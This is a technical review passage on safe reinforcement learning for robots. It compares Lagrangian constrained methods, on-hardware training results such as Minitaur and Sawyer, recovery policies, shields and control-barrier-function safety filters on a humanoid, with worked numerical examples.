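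| Task (return to reach) | CMBPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, walls (2,500) | 18 | 527 | 422 | 385 |
| Cheetah, obstacle (3,000) | 58 | 100 | 515 | 223 |
| Ant, circle (2,000) | 107 | 2,395 | 1,548 | 1,576 |

CMBPO had the lowest total cost on every task. Zanger and colleagues estimate that it needed 10 to 20 times fewer training steps, which allows a rough estimate of its cost per step. On the wall task, CMBPO's total cost was 29 times lower than CPO's, so its cost per step was perhaps 1.5 to 3 times lower. On the circle task, its total was 22 times lower, and shorter training could explain nearly all of that. On the cheetah task, its total was only 1.7 times lower, which implies a cost per step 6 to 12 times higher than CPO's if the saving in steps was the same there.

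This fits the CMBPO paper's observation that CMBPO kept to the limit slightly less consistently during training than the other constrained methods, which the paper attributes to poorer advantage estimates early on. In some cases CMBPO also ended with more reward than the others, and the paper suggests that temporary violations may have helped it explore. The totals come from four runs of CMBPO and two of each other method. CMBPO performed poorly in preliminary tests on Safety Gym, where the robot can't observe everything around it.

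## What has happened when these methods were used on real robots?

Almost every violation count so far comes from a simulator. Some engineers have run constrained learning directly on physical robots, so any falls during training happen on real hardware. More often, they train in simulation and copy the finished policy to the robot, which then never runs the early policies that cause most violations.

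### A quadruped that learned on the floor

*Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (Ha, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes how a small four-legged robot called Minitaur learned to walk forward and backward on a flat area of 5 by 2 metres. Training started from random network weights and used no simulated data. The algorithm was a form of SAC-Lagrangian, with two gradient steps per control step.

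The safety signal was the tilt of the robot's body:

$$f=\min\big(15^\circ-|\text{pitch}|,\;30^\circ-|\text{roll}|\big).$$

The tilt measure is positive while the body is within both angle limits and negative when it is beyond either. The constraint requires the measure's expected value to be at least zero. Like other near-miss costs, tilt gives the critic a signal even in episodes without a fall.

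The constraint still permits a lot of falling, because level steps offset tilted ones. If the robot walks level for 400 steps, 15° inside the limit, and then tips over during 10 steps that average 30° beyond it, the average over the episode is still about 14° inside the limit. A robot could fall like this in every episode and satisfy the constraint, and the multiplier would keep decreasing.

Training took about an hour and a half. Ha and colleagues report that in one session the robot fell 16 times and flipped over 33 times, and an automatic stand-up controller put it back on its feet all 49 times. Each recovery took more than 12 seconds, so the robot spent at least 10 of the 90 minutes getting up.

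The robot fell or flipped in about 18% of episodes if the 135 reported training episodes were for each direction, or 36% if they were the total for both. The first version of the paper gives about 60,000 steps, or 135 episodes, for both directions together, while the later version gives 60,000 steps for each direction. The later step count is probably correct, because it implies about 80,000 steps an hour, the same pace as an earlier study on the same robot.

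Ha and colleagues ran the comparison without the constraint in simulation, where they could repeat the training many times without damaging the robot. Over 150,000 steps and five seeds, the adaptive multiplier led to about 40 falls, far fewer than learning with no safety term. A fixed penalty weight of 1 led to even fewer, 10 on average, while a weight of 100 was too high. The lenient constraint may be one reason why the multiplier did worse than the best fixed weight. Ha and colleagues defend the multiplier by arguing that searching for the best weight on a physical robot is impractical, since each candidate would need its own training run with its own falls.

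The paper's best-known result is that the robot needed almost no human help. Two of three repeated runs on flat ground needed no intervention, and in the third a person had to free the robot from a corner twice. The earlier study, *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), had needed hundreds of manual resets to train a single policy over two hours. But most of this improvement came from equipment and scheduling. The stand-up controller got the robot back on its feet after falls. A scheduler picked the walking direction that pointed back to the centre of the area. Without the scheduler, the robot would have left the area 40 times in the session with the 49 recoveries. The number of interventions therefore measures how much work people had to do, and a robot that falls every two minutes can still need none.

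People had to intervene more often on more difficult surfaces, resetting the robot 20 to 30 times when it trained on a foam mattress (200,000 steps) and a rubber doormat with crevices (150,000 steps). Ha and colleagues attribute this mainly to the smaller training areas, and the stand-up controller also sometimes failed when a foot was stuck in a crevice. Some resets were for robots at the edge of the area, so the total is not a count of falls.

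Each walking direction had its own policy, critics and replay buffer, because sharing them had not clearly improved performance. The separation probably increased the number of falls, since the backward-walking policy could not use what the forward-walking policy had learned about dangerous tilts and had to learn it from its own falls.

### An arm that had to keep a cube in view

In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) trained a Sawyer robot arm with seven joints directly on the hardware. The arm held a 5 cm cube and had to move it to random targets while a camera tracked markers on the cube. Obstacles in front of the camera could hide the markers, and so could turning the wrist. The constraint required the camera to see the cube 95% of the time, which allows the cube to be out of view for 1.5 seconds in a 30-second episode of 600 steps.

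The method was also off-policy and Lagrangian. Unlike PPO-Lagrangian, it learned a separate multiplier for each state, using a network that generalizes between similar states. It also started the multipliers at their maximum, so at first nearly all the weight was on visibility. The arm learned to keep the cube in view within about 200 training steps. Its reaching began to improve only after that, and levelled off after about 2,500 steps. By then visibility had about 20% of the weight, which corresponds to a multiplier of 0.25.

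The robot learns the constraint before the task, which is attractive for safety. This order works when an easy safe behaviour exists, such as holding the cube up to the camera. Bohez and colleagues rejected methods such as CPO for their problem because these methods assume that the initial policy already satisfies the constraint.

The experiment provides little evidence about harm during training, because losing sight of a cube damages nothing and no constraint covered collisions. The arm's designers had limited its speed to 7 cm a second, or 3.5 mm per control step, and this limit probably did more to protect the hardware than the constraint did. Bohez and colleagues don't report how many hours the training took, how often the cube went out of view, how often a person intervened, or how the arm would have behaved without the constraint.

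The comparison of single and state-dependent multipliers used a simulated Minitaur, which had to walk at 0.5 m/s or faster with as little power as possible. With one multiplier for all states, the robot swung between walking too slowly and using too much power, the same oscillation that PPO-Lagrangian shows. With state-dependent multipliers, it stayed closer to the target, exceeding it by 0.05 m/s on average and using 143 watts. The largest of four fixed penalties made the robot stand still. With the other three, it exceeded the target by 0.13 to 0.26 m/s and used 251 to 808 watts.

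### Why a violation in simulation breaks nothing

A simulated robot starts each episode undamaged, so falls waste only some computing time. Magliano and colleagues write that safety violations in simulation "are not problematic", whereas on a real machine they may damage the robot or its surroundings, or hurt people. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, also consider safe exploration unimportant when a robot trains in simulation.

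When a policy is trained in simulation, constraints serve to keep it within the real robot's physical limits. A simulated motor can deliver torque that would burn out a real one, and a policy that gains speed from such torque will learn to use it. In *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion*, Lee, Schroth and colleagues (2023) observe that even high-fidelity simulations often bypass these limits, and they use constraints to restore them. The conference version, *Exploring Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), evaluates five constrained algorithms. In such work, a temporary violation during training doesn't matter as long as the finished policy stays within the motors' limits.

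### More than ten limits on a walking robot

Kim and colleagues trained controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot to cross difficult terrain. Engineers usually build such controllers by adding ten or more penalty terms to the reward and adjusting their weights, which Kim and colleagues say often takes several months. They kept three reward terms (following the commanded velocity, low torque and smooth actions) and turned the rest into constraints. They adjusted only the torque weight from one robot to the next.

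| Constraint | Cost charged at each step | What the limit applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Joint angle, joint speed, joint torque (three constraints) | 1 ÷ number of joints for a joint outside its range | average share of steps |
| Body contact | 1 if anything other than a foot touches the ground, or the robot touches itself | average share of steps |
| Height and tilt | 1 if the body is too low or too tilted | average share of steps |
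| Gait | 1 ÷ number of legs for a foot that is out of rhythm | average share of steps |
| Unwanted body motion | speed of bouncing, rolling and pitching | average value |
| Foot slip | speed of the contact points along the ground | average value |
| Foot clearance | height of the feet in mid-swing, with a minimum | average value |
| Foot height | height of the highest foot, with a maximum | average value |

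Limits in physical units are easier to choose than penalty weights. An engineer can read the permitted joint speeds from the robot's specification file and reuse the same gait constraint on a heavier robot.

Kim and colleagues call their constraints on the fraction of steps with a violation "probabilistic", but these are ordinary average-cost constraints with a small limit. They also divide the cost by the number of joints, which makes the constraints looser than they look. With 12 joints and a limit of 0.01, one joint could be outside its range on 12% of all steps. A torque constraint meant to prevent a single damaging spike would need a much smaller limit, or a margin below the motor's true maximum.

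To train the policy they adapted interior-point policy optimization (IPO), which adds the logarithm of the remaining margin to the reward. The logarithm falls steeply as the cost nears the limit, and beyond the limit it is undefined. A robot with random initial weights breaks many of its limits at once, so Kim and colleagues loosen each limit to suit the current policy:

$$d_i=\max\big(d,\;J_c(\pi_i)+\alpha d\big).$$

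If the real limit is 1, the current cost is 30 and α is 0.02, the limit for the next update is 30.02. Once the cost drops to 25, the limit becomes 25.02, and so on down to 1. Every policy therefore starts its update within the limit for that update, even if its cost is far above the real limit.

Loosening the limit also caps the penalty on cost. While the policy is over the real limit, the margin is always α*d*, so the logarithm penalizes each extra unit of cost equally, whether the robot is slightly over or far over. PPO-Lagrangian would keep raising its multiplier until the cost came down. With a fixed penalty, the policy can stay above the limit indefinitely if breaking it earns more reward than the penalty takes away. This risk is acceptable in simulation because an engineer can inspect the result and train again with other settings. On hardware, an untrained robot could keep falling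 while the loosened limit slowly tightened.

### Whether the deployed robots kept to their limits

A policy that meets its limits in simulation may break them on the real robot. Training usually varies friction, mass and other properties at random so that the policy can cope with differences between the simulator and reality. The constraint applies to the average over all these variants. If a policy never exceeds its torque limit in 95% of the variants but exceeds it on 20% of steps in the other 5%, the average is 1%. A real robot that resembles the difficult variants would still exceed the limit on 20% of steps.

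Kim and colleagues first train a "teacher" policy under the constraints, giving it information that can be measured exactly only in simulation, such as the friction of the ground. They then train a "student" policy to copy the teacher using only the robot's own sensors, and they run the student on the robot. The constraints apply only to the teacher's training, so any error the student makes in copying can break a limit.

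Their real-world evidence is mainly about robust walking and easier engineering. They contrast their work with earlier studies that used constraints for safety, and present reduced engineering effort as the new benefit. Crossing rough ground without falling shows that a robot has learned to walk, but not how often its motors exceeded their rated torque. To find that out, an engineer would have to log each constrained quantity on the hardware and compare it with its limit. Ding and colleagues did this for contact force on a physical arm, and the peaks still exceeded the simulated threshold.

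Later work on legged robots has mostly tried simpler ways to handle the constraints. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Léziart and colleagues, 2024) uses no multipliers or barriers. When the robot breaks a constraint, it has some chance of losing all future reward, as if the episode had ended. According to *CaT*, the robot always violates some constraint early in training, so enforcing the constraints too strictly from the start prevents it from learning at all. Chane-Sane and colleagues tested the resulting policies on Solo, a real four-legged robot, which crossed challenging obstacles.

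*End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) uses P3O, the method that subtracts a fixed multiple of any predicted excess cost. A humanoid's constraints have very different units, for example contact forces in hundreds of newtons and joint errors in hundredths of a radian. The paper's version divides each cost advantage by its standard deviation so that a penalty weight has a similar effect on every constraint. *ECO* (2026), which trains a humanoid to walk under a constraint on energy use, compared PPO-Lagrangian with IPO and P3O and chose PPO-Lagrangian. The trained policy was then transferred directly to the real robot. That choice supports using PPO-Lagrangian to prepare a policy for hardware, but it doesn't show how safely a humanoid would learn on hardware, and an energy constraint wouldn't stop the robot from falling.

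### How much data a real robot can supply

The next table shows how many hours each of several training runs would take on a robot at the pace of the Minitaur experiments, about 80,000 steps an hour. The last column shows how many multiplier updates PPO-Lagrangian would make in each run with the 20,000-step epochs that Spoor and colleagues used.

| Training run | Steps | Hours on the robot | Multiplier updates |
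|---|---|---|---|
| Minitaur, two directions on flat ground | 120,000 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Minitaur, two directions on a mattress | 200,000 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Minitaur, four directions | 320,000 | 4 | 16 |
| Typical benchmark run | 10,000,000 | 125 | 500 |
| Benchmark run of Spoor and colleagues | 35,000,000 | 438 | 1,750 |

A benchmark run of 10 million steps would take more than five days of continuous operation, and one of 35 million would take 18 days. If the Minitaur had kept falling and flipping at the same rate for 10 million steps, it would have done so about 4,000 times. The actual number would be lower because the robot improves, but even 400 would be a lot because, as Ha and colleagues note, falls can easily damage the motors.

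The number of multiplier updates matters as much as the hours of training. In the time the Minitaur needed to learn two gaits, PPO-Lagrangian would have updated its multiplier six times. In the benchmark runs, the multiplier overshot and settled over dozens of epochs, so the robot would still be in its first period of violation when training ended. Smaller epochs would allow more updates, but each would use a noisier estimate of the cost. This is a practical reason why Ha et al. and Bohez et al. both used off-policy methods, which can update at every step.

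On-robot learning has also become faster since 2020. *A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) reports that a four-legged robot learned to walk in 20 minutes, directly on flat ground, mulch, grass and a hiking trail. At an assumed 20 steps a second, that is 24,000 steps, or roughly one epoch of PPO-Lagrangian. A shorter run leaves less time for falls, but the number of falls can't be inferred from training time alone, since a robot that fell every 30 seconds would still fall 40 times in 20 minutes.

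### What on-robot learners use instead of a budget

Smith and colleagues attribute the speed of their system to recent algorithms and software and to "a carefully tuned robot controller". This controller turns the policy's outputs into motor commands, so it shapes the robot's movements even before the policy has learned anything. A cost budget affects those movements only through what the robot learns from its mistakes.

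Ha and colleagues also used such measures alongside their constraint. They used weak position control in the motors and a low-pass filter with a cutoff of 5 Hz, which smoothed the random exploration and so reduced wear. They hung the power and data cables from a hinged rod above the robot because the robot kept getting tangled in them. These measures aren't part of the constrained problem that the algorithm solves, and the experiments don't separate their effect on damage from that of the multiplier.

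For fast contact tasks, researchers have turned to stricter methods. One of these, ATACOM, changes each action before the robot carries it out so that the motion stays within known constraints. Magliano and colleagues tested their extension of ATACOM only in simulation, but an earlier team that included some of them used ATACOM itself to fine-tune policies on a real robot that plays air hockey. ATACOM needs a model of the robot's dynamics and constraints written as formulas or learned from data. Kim and colleagues note that several earlier projects that trained directly on hardware used an additional safe policy, which took over when the robot reached an unsafe state.

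## What do recovery policies and runtime safety filters add?

PPO-Lagrangian and CPO reduce unsafe events by changing the policy, so dangerous actions remain possible until enough updates have made them unlikely. Recovery policies and runtime filters add a check on each action just before the robot carries it out, and replace the action if it looks dangerous. This can protect a robot whose policy is still close to random, but only if the check already includes some knowledge of what is dangerous.

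### A task policy and a recovery policy

*Recovery RL*, by Thananjeyan and colleagues, gets this knowledge from recorded violations. It trains a task policy only to earn reward and a recovery policy only to avoid violations.

1. Before training, engineers collect examples of violations, for instance by steering the robot into obstacles at low speed.
2. A safety critic learns from these examples to estimate $Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)$, the discounted probability of a future violation after action *a* in state *s*.
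3. At each step of training, the task policy proposes an action, and the algorithm compares its estimated risk with a threshold ε:
$$a_{\text{executed}}=\begin{cases}a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a_{\text{task}})\le\varepsilon,\\ a_{\text{recovery}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$
4. The new experience trains both policies and the critic further.

When the task policy finds a dangerous shortcut, PPO-Lagrangian needs many epochs of excess cost to raise λ. With a recovery policy, the robot can avoid the shortcut on the first attempt if the critic's estimate is accurate. This approach also has no multiplier that can climb too high and make the task policy overly conservative.

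The threshold and the discount factor determine how early the recovery policy takes over. In the earlier safety critic example (γ = 0.9, threshold 0.1), it takes over at most 21 steps before a certain fall. At 50 steps a second, that leaves at most 0.42 seconds to catch the robot.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL in six simulated settings, including two manipulation tasks with a lot of contact, and on one physical robot. They compared it with five earlier methods that handle safety and reward together, through reward shaping or constrained optimization, which includes Lagrangian methods. Recovery RL outperformed all five in every setting. On the physical robot, its trade-off between successes and violations was three times better. That could mean a third of the violations for the same number of successes, which would reduce damage to the robot, or three times the successes with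 no reduction in violations.

### Whether the backup could still save the robot

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) keeps the two policies but changes what the critic estimates. Recovery RL's critic estimates the risk if the robot continues with its usual mixture of task and recovery actions. While the task policy is reckless, that risk can be high even after an action from which the recovery policy could easily have kept the robot safe. *RECREG* therefore estimates the risk if the recovery policy takes over immediately after the action.

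Suppose a wheeled robot is about to enter a narrow corridor. If it continues as usual, it hits a wall in 5% of attempts. If the backup policy takes over at the entrance, it hits a wall in 0.1%. With a risk threshold of 1%, Recovery RL keeps the robot out of the corridor and RECREG lets it enter.

The rule also leads to a guarantee. RECREG allows an action at step *t* only if

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\text{ever unsafe}\mid \text{take } a_t,\text{ then follow the backup}\big)<\varepsilon_t,\qquad \sum_t\varepsilon_t\le\varepsilon.$$

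The probability of a violation in an episode is then at most ε, whatever the task policy proposes. The proof requires that the backup policy can keep the robot safe from its starting state and that the algorithm checks the condition correctly.

The second requirement is hard to meet. If a designer allows violations in 5% of episodes and splits this allowance equally over 1,000 steps, each step is allowed a risk of 0.00005. Confirming a risk that small from trials alone would take about 60,000 trials without a violation. Goodall and Belardinelli consider the equal split too conservative, and suggest deducting only each step's immediate risk and carrying the rest forward.

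The guarantee holds from the first step of training if the transition probabilities are known. If the algorithm has to estimate them, the guarantee holds with high probability after enough visits to every state and action. A model-free version learns the risk directly, and its guarantee holds only after learning converges.

Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG with PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO on small simulated problems, including grid worlds and a simple Pacman, with ten seeds each. RECREG reached the required safety probability in almost all cases, and the exceptions were mainly on the larger problems. The other methods met the requirement less consistently, and often earned less reward when they did. The scores cover only the last 100 training episodes, so they don't show which method caused fewer violations earlier in training.

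A shield of this kind needs a working backup policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) builds one in two parts for tasks such as making a robot run fast without falling. A recovery policy, which can itself be trained with reinforcement learning, drives the robot towards a state in which it can stay safely, such as standing still. A simple feedback controller then holds it there. The shield looks ahead with a model of the robot's dynamics and switches to the backup when it can't certify the proposed action as safe.

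### Checking a whole manoeuvre

An action that is safe for one step can make an accident unavoidable a few steps later. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) therefore check whole manoeuvres, called options, such as driving to the next intersection. A critic learns the probability that an option will finish without a violation, and the shield multiplies the policy's preference for each option by that probability.

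Suppose the policy would turn right with probability 0.7 and go down with probability 0.3, and the critic rates these actions as safe with probabilities 0.05 and 0.9. Multiplying each action's two probabilities gives 0.035 and 0.27. After rescaling, the agent goes down 89% of the time and still turns right 11% of the time, because the shield makes dangerous actions less likely without forbidding them.

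Ascari and colleagues counted violations throughout training, with ten seeds, and compared the shield with a Lagrangian version of PPO that chose between the same options. On a large city map, the shield reduced violations by 83% when its critic learned alongside the policy, and to almost none when the critic had learned beforehand. On a smaller map, where the agent involuntarily repeated its previous move 30% of the time, the reductions were 80% and 99%, respectively.

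This is direct evidence that a shield can reduce harm during learning, but the conditions were easy. The city was a grid, the sensors were noise-free, and the designers supplied both the options and correct safety rules. Training the critic beforehand also takes data, and collecting it on hardware raises the same problem as Recovery RL's recorded violations.

### The nearest safe action

The methods above choose between actions or policies. A safety filter can instead alter an action as little as possible. For this the engineer writes a barrier function *h*(*s*) that is positive in safe states and zero at the limit, such as the distance to a wall. The control barrier function condition is

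$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha\,h(s).$$

The margin may shrink no faster than α times its current value. With α = 1 per second, a robot 2 metres from the wall may approach at up to 2 metres per second, and a robot 0.5 metres away may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second. A robot that starts with a positive margin and always meets the condition never reaches the wall, because after *t* seconds the margin is at least $h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$.

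If the robot's motion follows $\dot s=f(s)+G(s)\,a$, the condition is linear in the action *a*. The filter can then find the permitted action closest to the policy's proposal by solving a quadratic program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly:

$$\min_{a}\;\|a-a_{\text{policy}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\nabla h(s)^\top\big(f(s)+G(s)\,a\big)\ge-\alpha\,h(s).$$

Suppose the robot is 0.8 metres from the wall and its policy outputs a velocity of 1.5 metres a second towards the wall and 1 metre a second along it. The filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 0.8 metres a second and leaves the speed along it unchanged. If the policy's action already meets the condition, the filter doesn't change it.

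Real motors control acceleration, not speed, which makes the condition more complicated. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, use the following rule for a joint with angle *q* and upper limit $q_{\max}$:

$$\ddot q\le-\omega\,\dot q+\frac{\omega^2}{4\zeta^2}\,(q_{\max}-q),$$

where ω sets how late the joint may brake and ζ ≥ 1 adds caution. With ω = 10 and ζ = 1, a joint that is 0.2 radians from its limit and turning at 1 radian a second has to slow down by at least 5 radians per second squared. It then approaches the limit without crossing it.

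If the same joint turns at 2 radians a second, the rule requires three times the braking, and the joint can still cross its limit after 0.2 seconds. The set of safe states must therefore depend on speed, and the guarantee holds only if the robot starts inside this set.

### A filter on a walking humanoid

Muraccioli and colleagues combined limits on joint position, speed, torque and self-collision in a single quadratic program, Acc-CBF-QP. They tested it on a Unitree H1, a humanoid with 19 joints. Its walking policy was trained using PPO with the random terminations of *CaT*, a safe reinforcement learning method that is not Lagrangian. The policy had learned to respect joint position and torque limits and to keep its ankles apart. The Acc-CBF-QP filter added limits on joint speed and on collisions between other body parts.

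One version of the filter stays as close as possible to the policy's torques, and the other to the accelerations those torques would produce. The table shows violations per second on the real robot, counted over all joints.

| Limit | Policy alone | Filter, torque version | Filter, acceleration version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
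| Self-collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The torque version reduced the total by 92%, mainly by removing every torque violation. The benefit for joint speed was small, and the acceleration version made speed violations more frequent. Both versions eliminated all violations in simulation. Muraccioli and colleagues think that delays in estimating the forces at each footfall contributed to the violations that remained on hardware.

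In their analysis, if unmodelled forces can change a joint's acceleration by at most δ, its speed can exceed the limit by at most δ/ω. With δ = 5 and ω = 10, the excess is at most 0.5 radians per second.

In these tests, the policy had finished learning before it ran on the robot, and each controller ran for about a minute. The results therefore show that a filter can correct a finished policy, but not how many violations it would prevent during training.

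The filter also didn't prevent falls, which none of the limits in the program cover. In 200 simulated trials at high commanded speeds, trials with the policy alone lasted a median of 2.59 seconds, and all ended when a joint passed its limit or body parts collided. With the torque version of the filter, the median was 3.10 seconds and every trial ended in a fall.

### A hard override and a Lagrangian penalty

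*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) compared a hard override with a Lagrange multiplier on the same safety rule. The tasks were balancing a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. At each decision the policy chose a command and how long to hold it, with extra reward for long holds, which reduce communication.

Before each command, a run-time assurance layer (a monitor paired with a simple backup controller) predicts the angle *q* at the end of the interval τ:

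$$\hat q=q+\tau\,\dot q+\tfrac12\,\tau^2\,\ddot q.$$

If the quadrotor is tilted at 5° and rotating at 60° a second with no angular acceleration, holding the command for 0.3 seconds would take the tilt to 23°. If that angle exceeds the threshold, the backup controller takes over and holds its own command for the shortest interval. In the Lagrangian version, the quadrotor still executes the policy's command, but the reward is reduced by λ.

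With the Lagrangian multiplier, the hard-violation rate on the quadrotor was 35.40% at the best point of training and 59.35% at the end. On the pendulum it ended at 43%, with a standard deviation of 49 over three seeds, so the multiplier probably worked in some runs and failed badly in others. The override had no hard violations by construction. The Lagrangian policies also held their commands for 21% to 52% less time, so they earned less of the reward for long intervals.

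The comparison doesn't prove that multipliers always do worse. Both methods above used DQN, a learner that chooses from a fixed list of actions. When Haroon and colleagues used SAC in a harder task with a three-dimensional quadrotor, the Lagrangian version had no hard violations and matched the override on interval length. The rates come from test episodes with saved policies, so they don't count violations during training.

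In the same simulations, the override improved learning. Without the override and its penalty, the best intervals were shorter by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84. A learner with a reliable backup can try long intervals without ending the episode in a crash.

### Learning on the constraint manifold

ATACOM, the method from the air-hockey trials, changes the meaning of the policy's actions so that every possible output produces a safe movement. It adds a slack variable μ to each constraint *k*(*s*) ≤ 0, so that

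$$k(s)+\mu=0.$$

The slack μ is the remaining distance to the limit. All pairs of states and slacks that satisfy the equation form a surface called the constraint manifold, and the controller allows only movements along it. Moving closer to a limit reduces the slack, and the speed at which the slack can change is proportional to $e^{\beta\mu}-1$. With β = 2, this factor is 6.4 at μ = 1 and 0.02 at μ = 0.01, so movement towards the limit almost stops near it.

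*Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024) reports that its method lets a learner sample arbitrary actions and stay safe, with only bounded violations under disturbances. The method needs only matrix operations rather than an optimization at every step. It also includes a term that pulls the robot back if a disturbance has pushed it past a limit.

The original version slows movement away from a limit as well as towards it, so a robot near a limit has difficulty leaving. Magliano and colleagues' version ignores any constraint that the proposed action would move the robot away from. In simulated air hockey and drone flight, with 15 seeds, the robot learned faster with this change. Violations were generally lower or similar, except in the first epochs, when the looser rule allowed more movement. All versions had violations close to zero.

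The constraint has to describe a region in which the robot can always remain, called a forward-invariant set. A limit on position alone does not describe such a region, because a fast-moving joint may be unable to stop in time. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested this in air hockey with a simulated three-joint arm. With a constraint that lacked this property, ATACOM had about the same return and cost as unconstrained SAC, so the filter barely helped. D-ATACOM, a version that learns the constraint from data, was safer than the baselines in this task but learned more slowly.

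### Training with a multiplier and a filter together

A multiplier and a filter interfere with each other if both cover the same harm. Suppose a wheeled robot has a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode, the multiplier λ is 2, and a filter now blocks every unsafe action. The measured cost is zero, so with a multiplier learning rate of 0.02, λ falls by 0.5 per epoch and reaches zero after four epochs. PPO-Lagrangian then becomes ordinary PPO. The policy can drift back towards the hazard, and the filter stops the robot each time.

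An imperfect filter can have the same effect. If it misses 1% of unsafe actions, a policy that proposes an unsafe action at all 1,000 steps has a cost of only 10. This is under the limit, so λ still falls to zero.

A policy can depend on the filter without causing violations as long as the filter works and stays on the robot. But if a sensor failure disables the filter for 10 seconds at 50 steps a second, a policy that proposes unsafe actions half the time takes 250 unsafe steps, compared with about 12 for one that proposes them 2.5% of the time. Frequent corrections may also make the robot's movement jerky and wear out the motors.

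#### Charging for interventions

One remedy is to assign a cost to each filter intervention, whether or not any harm occurs. The limit *d* then applies to interventions, and λ rises until the policy proposes fewer unsafe actions. The multiplier still overshoots and oscillates, but this causes extra interventions instead of extra collisions. In an earlier example, PPO-Lagrangian needed at least 2,000 unsafe steps beyond the budget to raise λ from 0 to 2. With this remedy, those steps would be interventions. Interventions are also more frequent than accidents, so the cost critic has more examples to learn from.

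*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) describes SAILR, an earlier, related method. SAILR replaces an action if its estimated future cost is sufficiently higher than that of the backup policy's action, and it gives the policy a fixed penalty for proposing the replaced action.

With a fixed penalty, the designer must again guess how large to make it. Haroon and colleagues deducted 100 from the reward for each override, and in most of their tasks the policies rarely triggered one. But when they forced the pendulum's policy to always use one long interval, the override acted on 80.6% of steps despite the penalty. PPO also did badly, either falling back to the shortest interval or triggering the override repeatedly. They attribute this to rare, large penalties being easier to learn from with a replay buffer, which PPO doesn't use. A multiplier on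 interventions would adjust the penalty automatically, but it would add its own delay.

A fixed penalty treats all corrections alike, which suits a switch between two policies better than a barrier filter. On the H1, the torque version of the filter changed the policy's torques by 2.6 newton metres on average and by at most 39.4. A penalty proportional to the size of the correction would mostly discourage the large ones. With either penalty, the policy also learns to avoid safe actions that the filter wrongly corrects. If the safety margin around a table is 10 centimetres wider than necessary, the robot learns to keep out of usable space.

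#### What to store in the replay buffer

An off-policy learner also has to record which action the robot took. Suppose the policy proposes driving forward at the edge of a staircase and the filter brakes instead. The table compares three ways to store this step.

| Stored record | What the reward critic learns about driving forward | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action with the real outcome | it is as good as braking | the policy has no reason to stop proposing it |
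| Executed action with the real outcome | nothing | the critic may go on overestimating it |
| Executed action with the real outcome, and proposed action with a value of zero | it is worthless | a wrong rejection lowers the value of a good action |

Recovery RL stores the proposed action, which treats the filter as part of the environment. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that the task policy can then get stuck proposing unsafe, high-reward actions. RECREG therefore uses the third method.

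Assigning a rejected action a value of zero discourages it only if rewards are never negative, as the proof assumes. If a robot's only reward is −0.5 per step for energy use, the discounted value of any allowed action is about −50 with γ = 0.99. A rejected action with a value of zero would then look better than every allowed one. The designer would have to shift the rewards or assign rejected actions a lower value.

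The cost critic has to be trained on the executed action. If it were trained on the actions the policy proposes, it would learn that driving off a staircase is harmless, which is true only while the safety filter works. PPO-Lagrangian's policy update, however, has to use the proposed action, because it compares the new and old probabilities of an action the policy sampled, and the filter's substitute didn't come from the policy. The simplest way to signal an intervention to the policy is therefore to add a penalty when the filter steps in.

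#### Dividing the hazards

The designer can also use the filter and the multiplier λ for different constraints. The filter handles limits that have a formula, such as joint angles, torque and the distance to a fixed wall. The multiplier handles harms that have no formula, such as falls, slipping or gear wear. The measured cost then stays above zero as long as those harms occur, so λ doesn't collapse.

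The H1 trials suggest how this could work for a legged robot. The filter prevented joint and collision violations, and all the remaining failures in the fast-walking trials were falls, which a fall constraint in training would target. A filter can also hinder the policy, for instance by limiting the torque a robot needs to catch itself. The trials show no sign of this, since the filtered policy stayed upright about as long as a version that ignored every limit.

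Muraccioli and colleagues added the filter after training, so they didn't test this combination. They warn that adding it early in training may restrict exploration too much, and that adding it late may have little effect if the policy already avoids most violations.

### Where filters fail

A barrier filter's accuracy is limited by the accuracy of its model. The mass in the H1's official description differed from the robot's real mass by more than 8 kilograms, over 10% of its weight. Muraccioli and colleagues had to add known masses to the model and then estimate the remaining errors while the robot walked. For falls, defining the safe set is a harder problem, because no simple formula describes all the combinations of posture, speed and foot position from which a humanoid can recover.

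Sometimes no action satisfies every limit. In the earlier joint example, raising ω from 10 to 100 would let the joint approach its limit at 10 radians a second from 0.2 radians away. It would then have to brake at 500 radians per second squared, and if its motor can't deliver that, the position and torque limits conflict. In simulation on uneven ground, the H1's program had such conflicts at a rate of about 5% for the torque version and 11% for the acceleration version. The controller then either damped the joints or returned to the policy's own command with a cap on torque, and both fallbacks give up the guarantee. Similarly, ATACOM in practice can't handle more active limits at once than the robot has independent controls.

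Sensor errors also undermine the check. The H1 has no force sensors in its feet, so the filter had to infer ground contact from estimated torques at the knees. A barrier filter that overestimates the distance to a wall by 10 centimetres will let the robot hit the wall at low speed, even though the filter calculates that every limit is met. Engineers can widen the margin by the largest expected error, but this leaves the robot less usable space.

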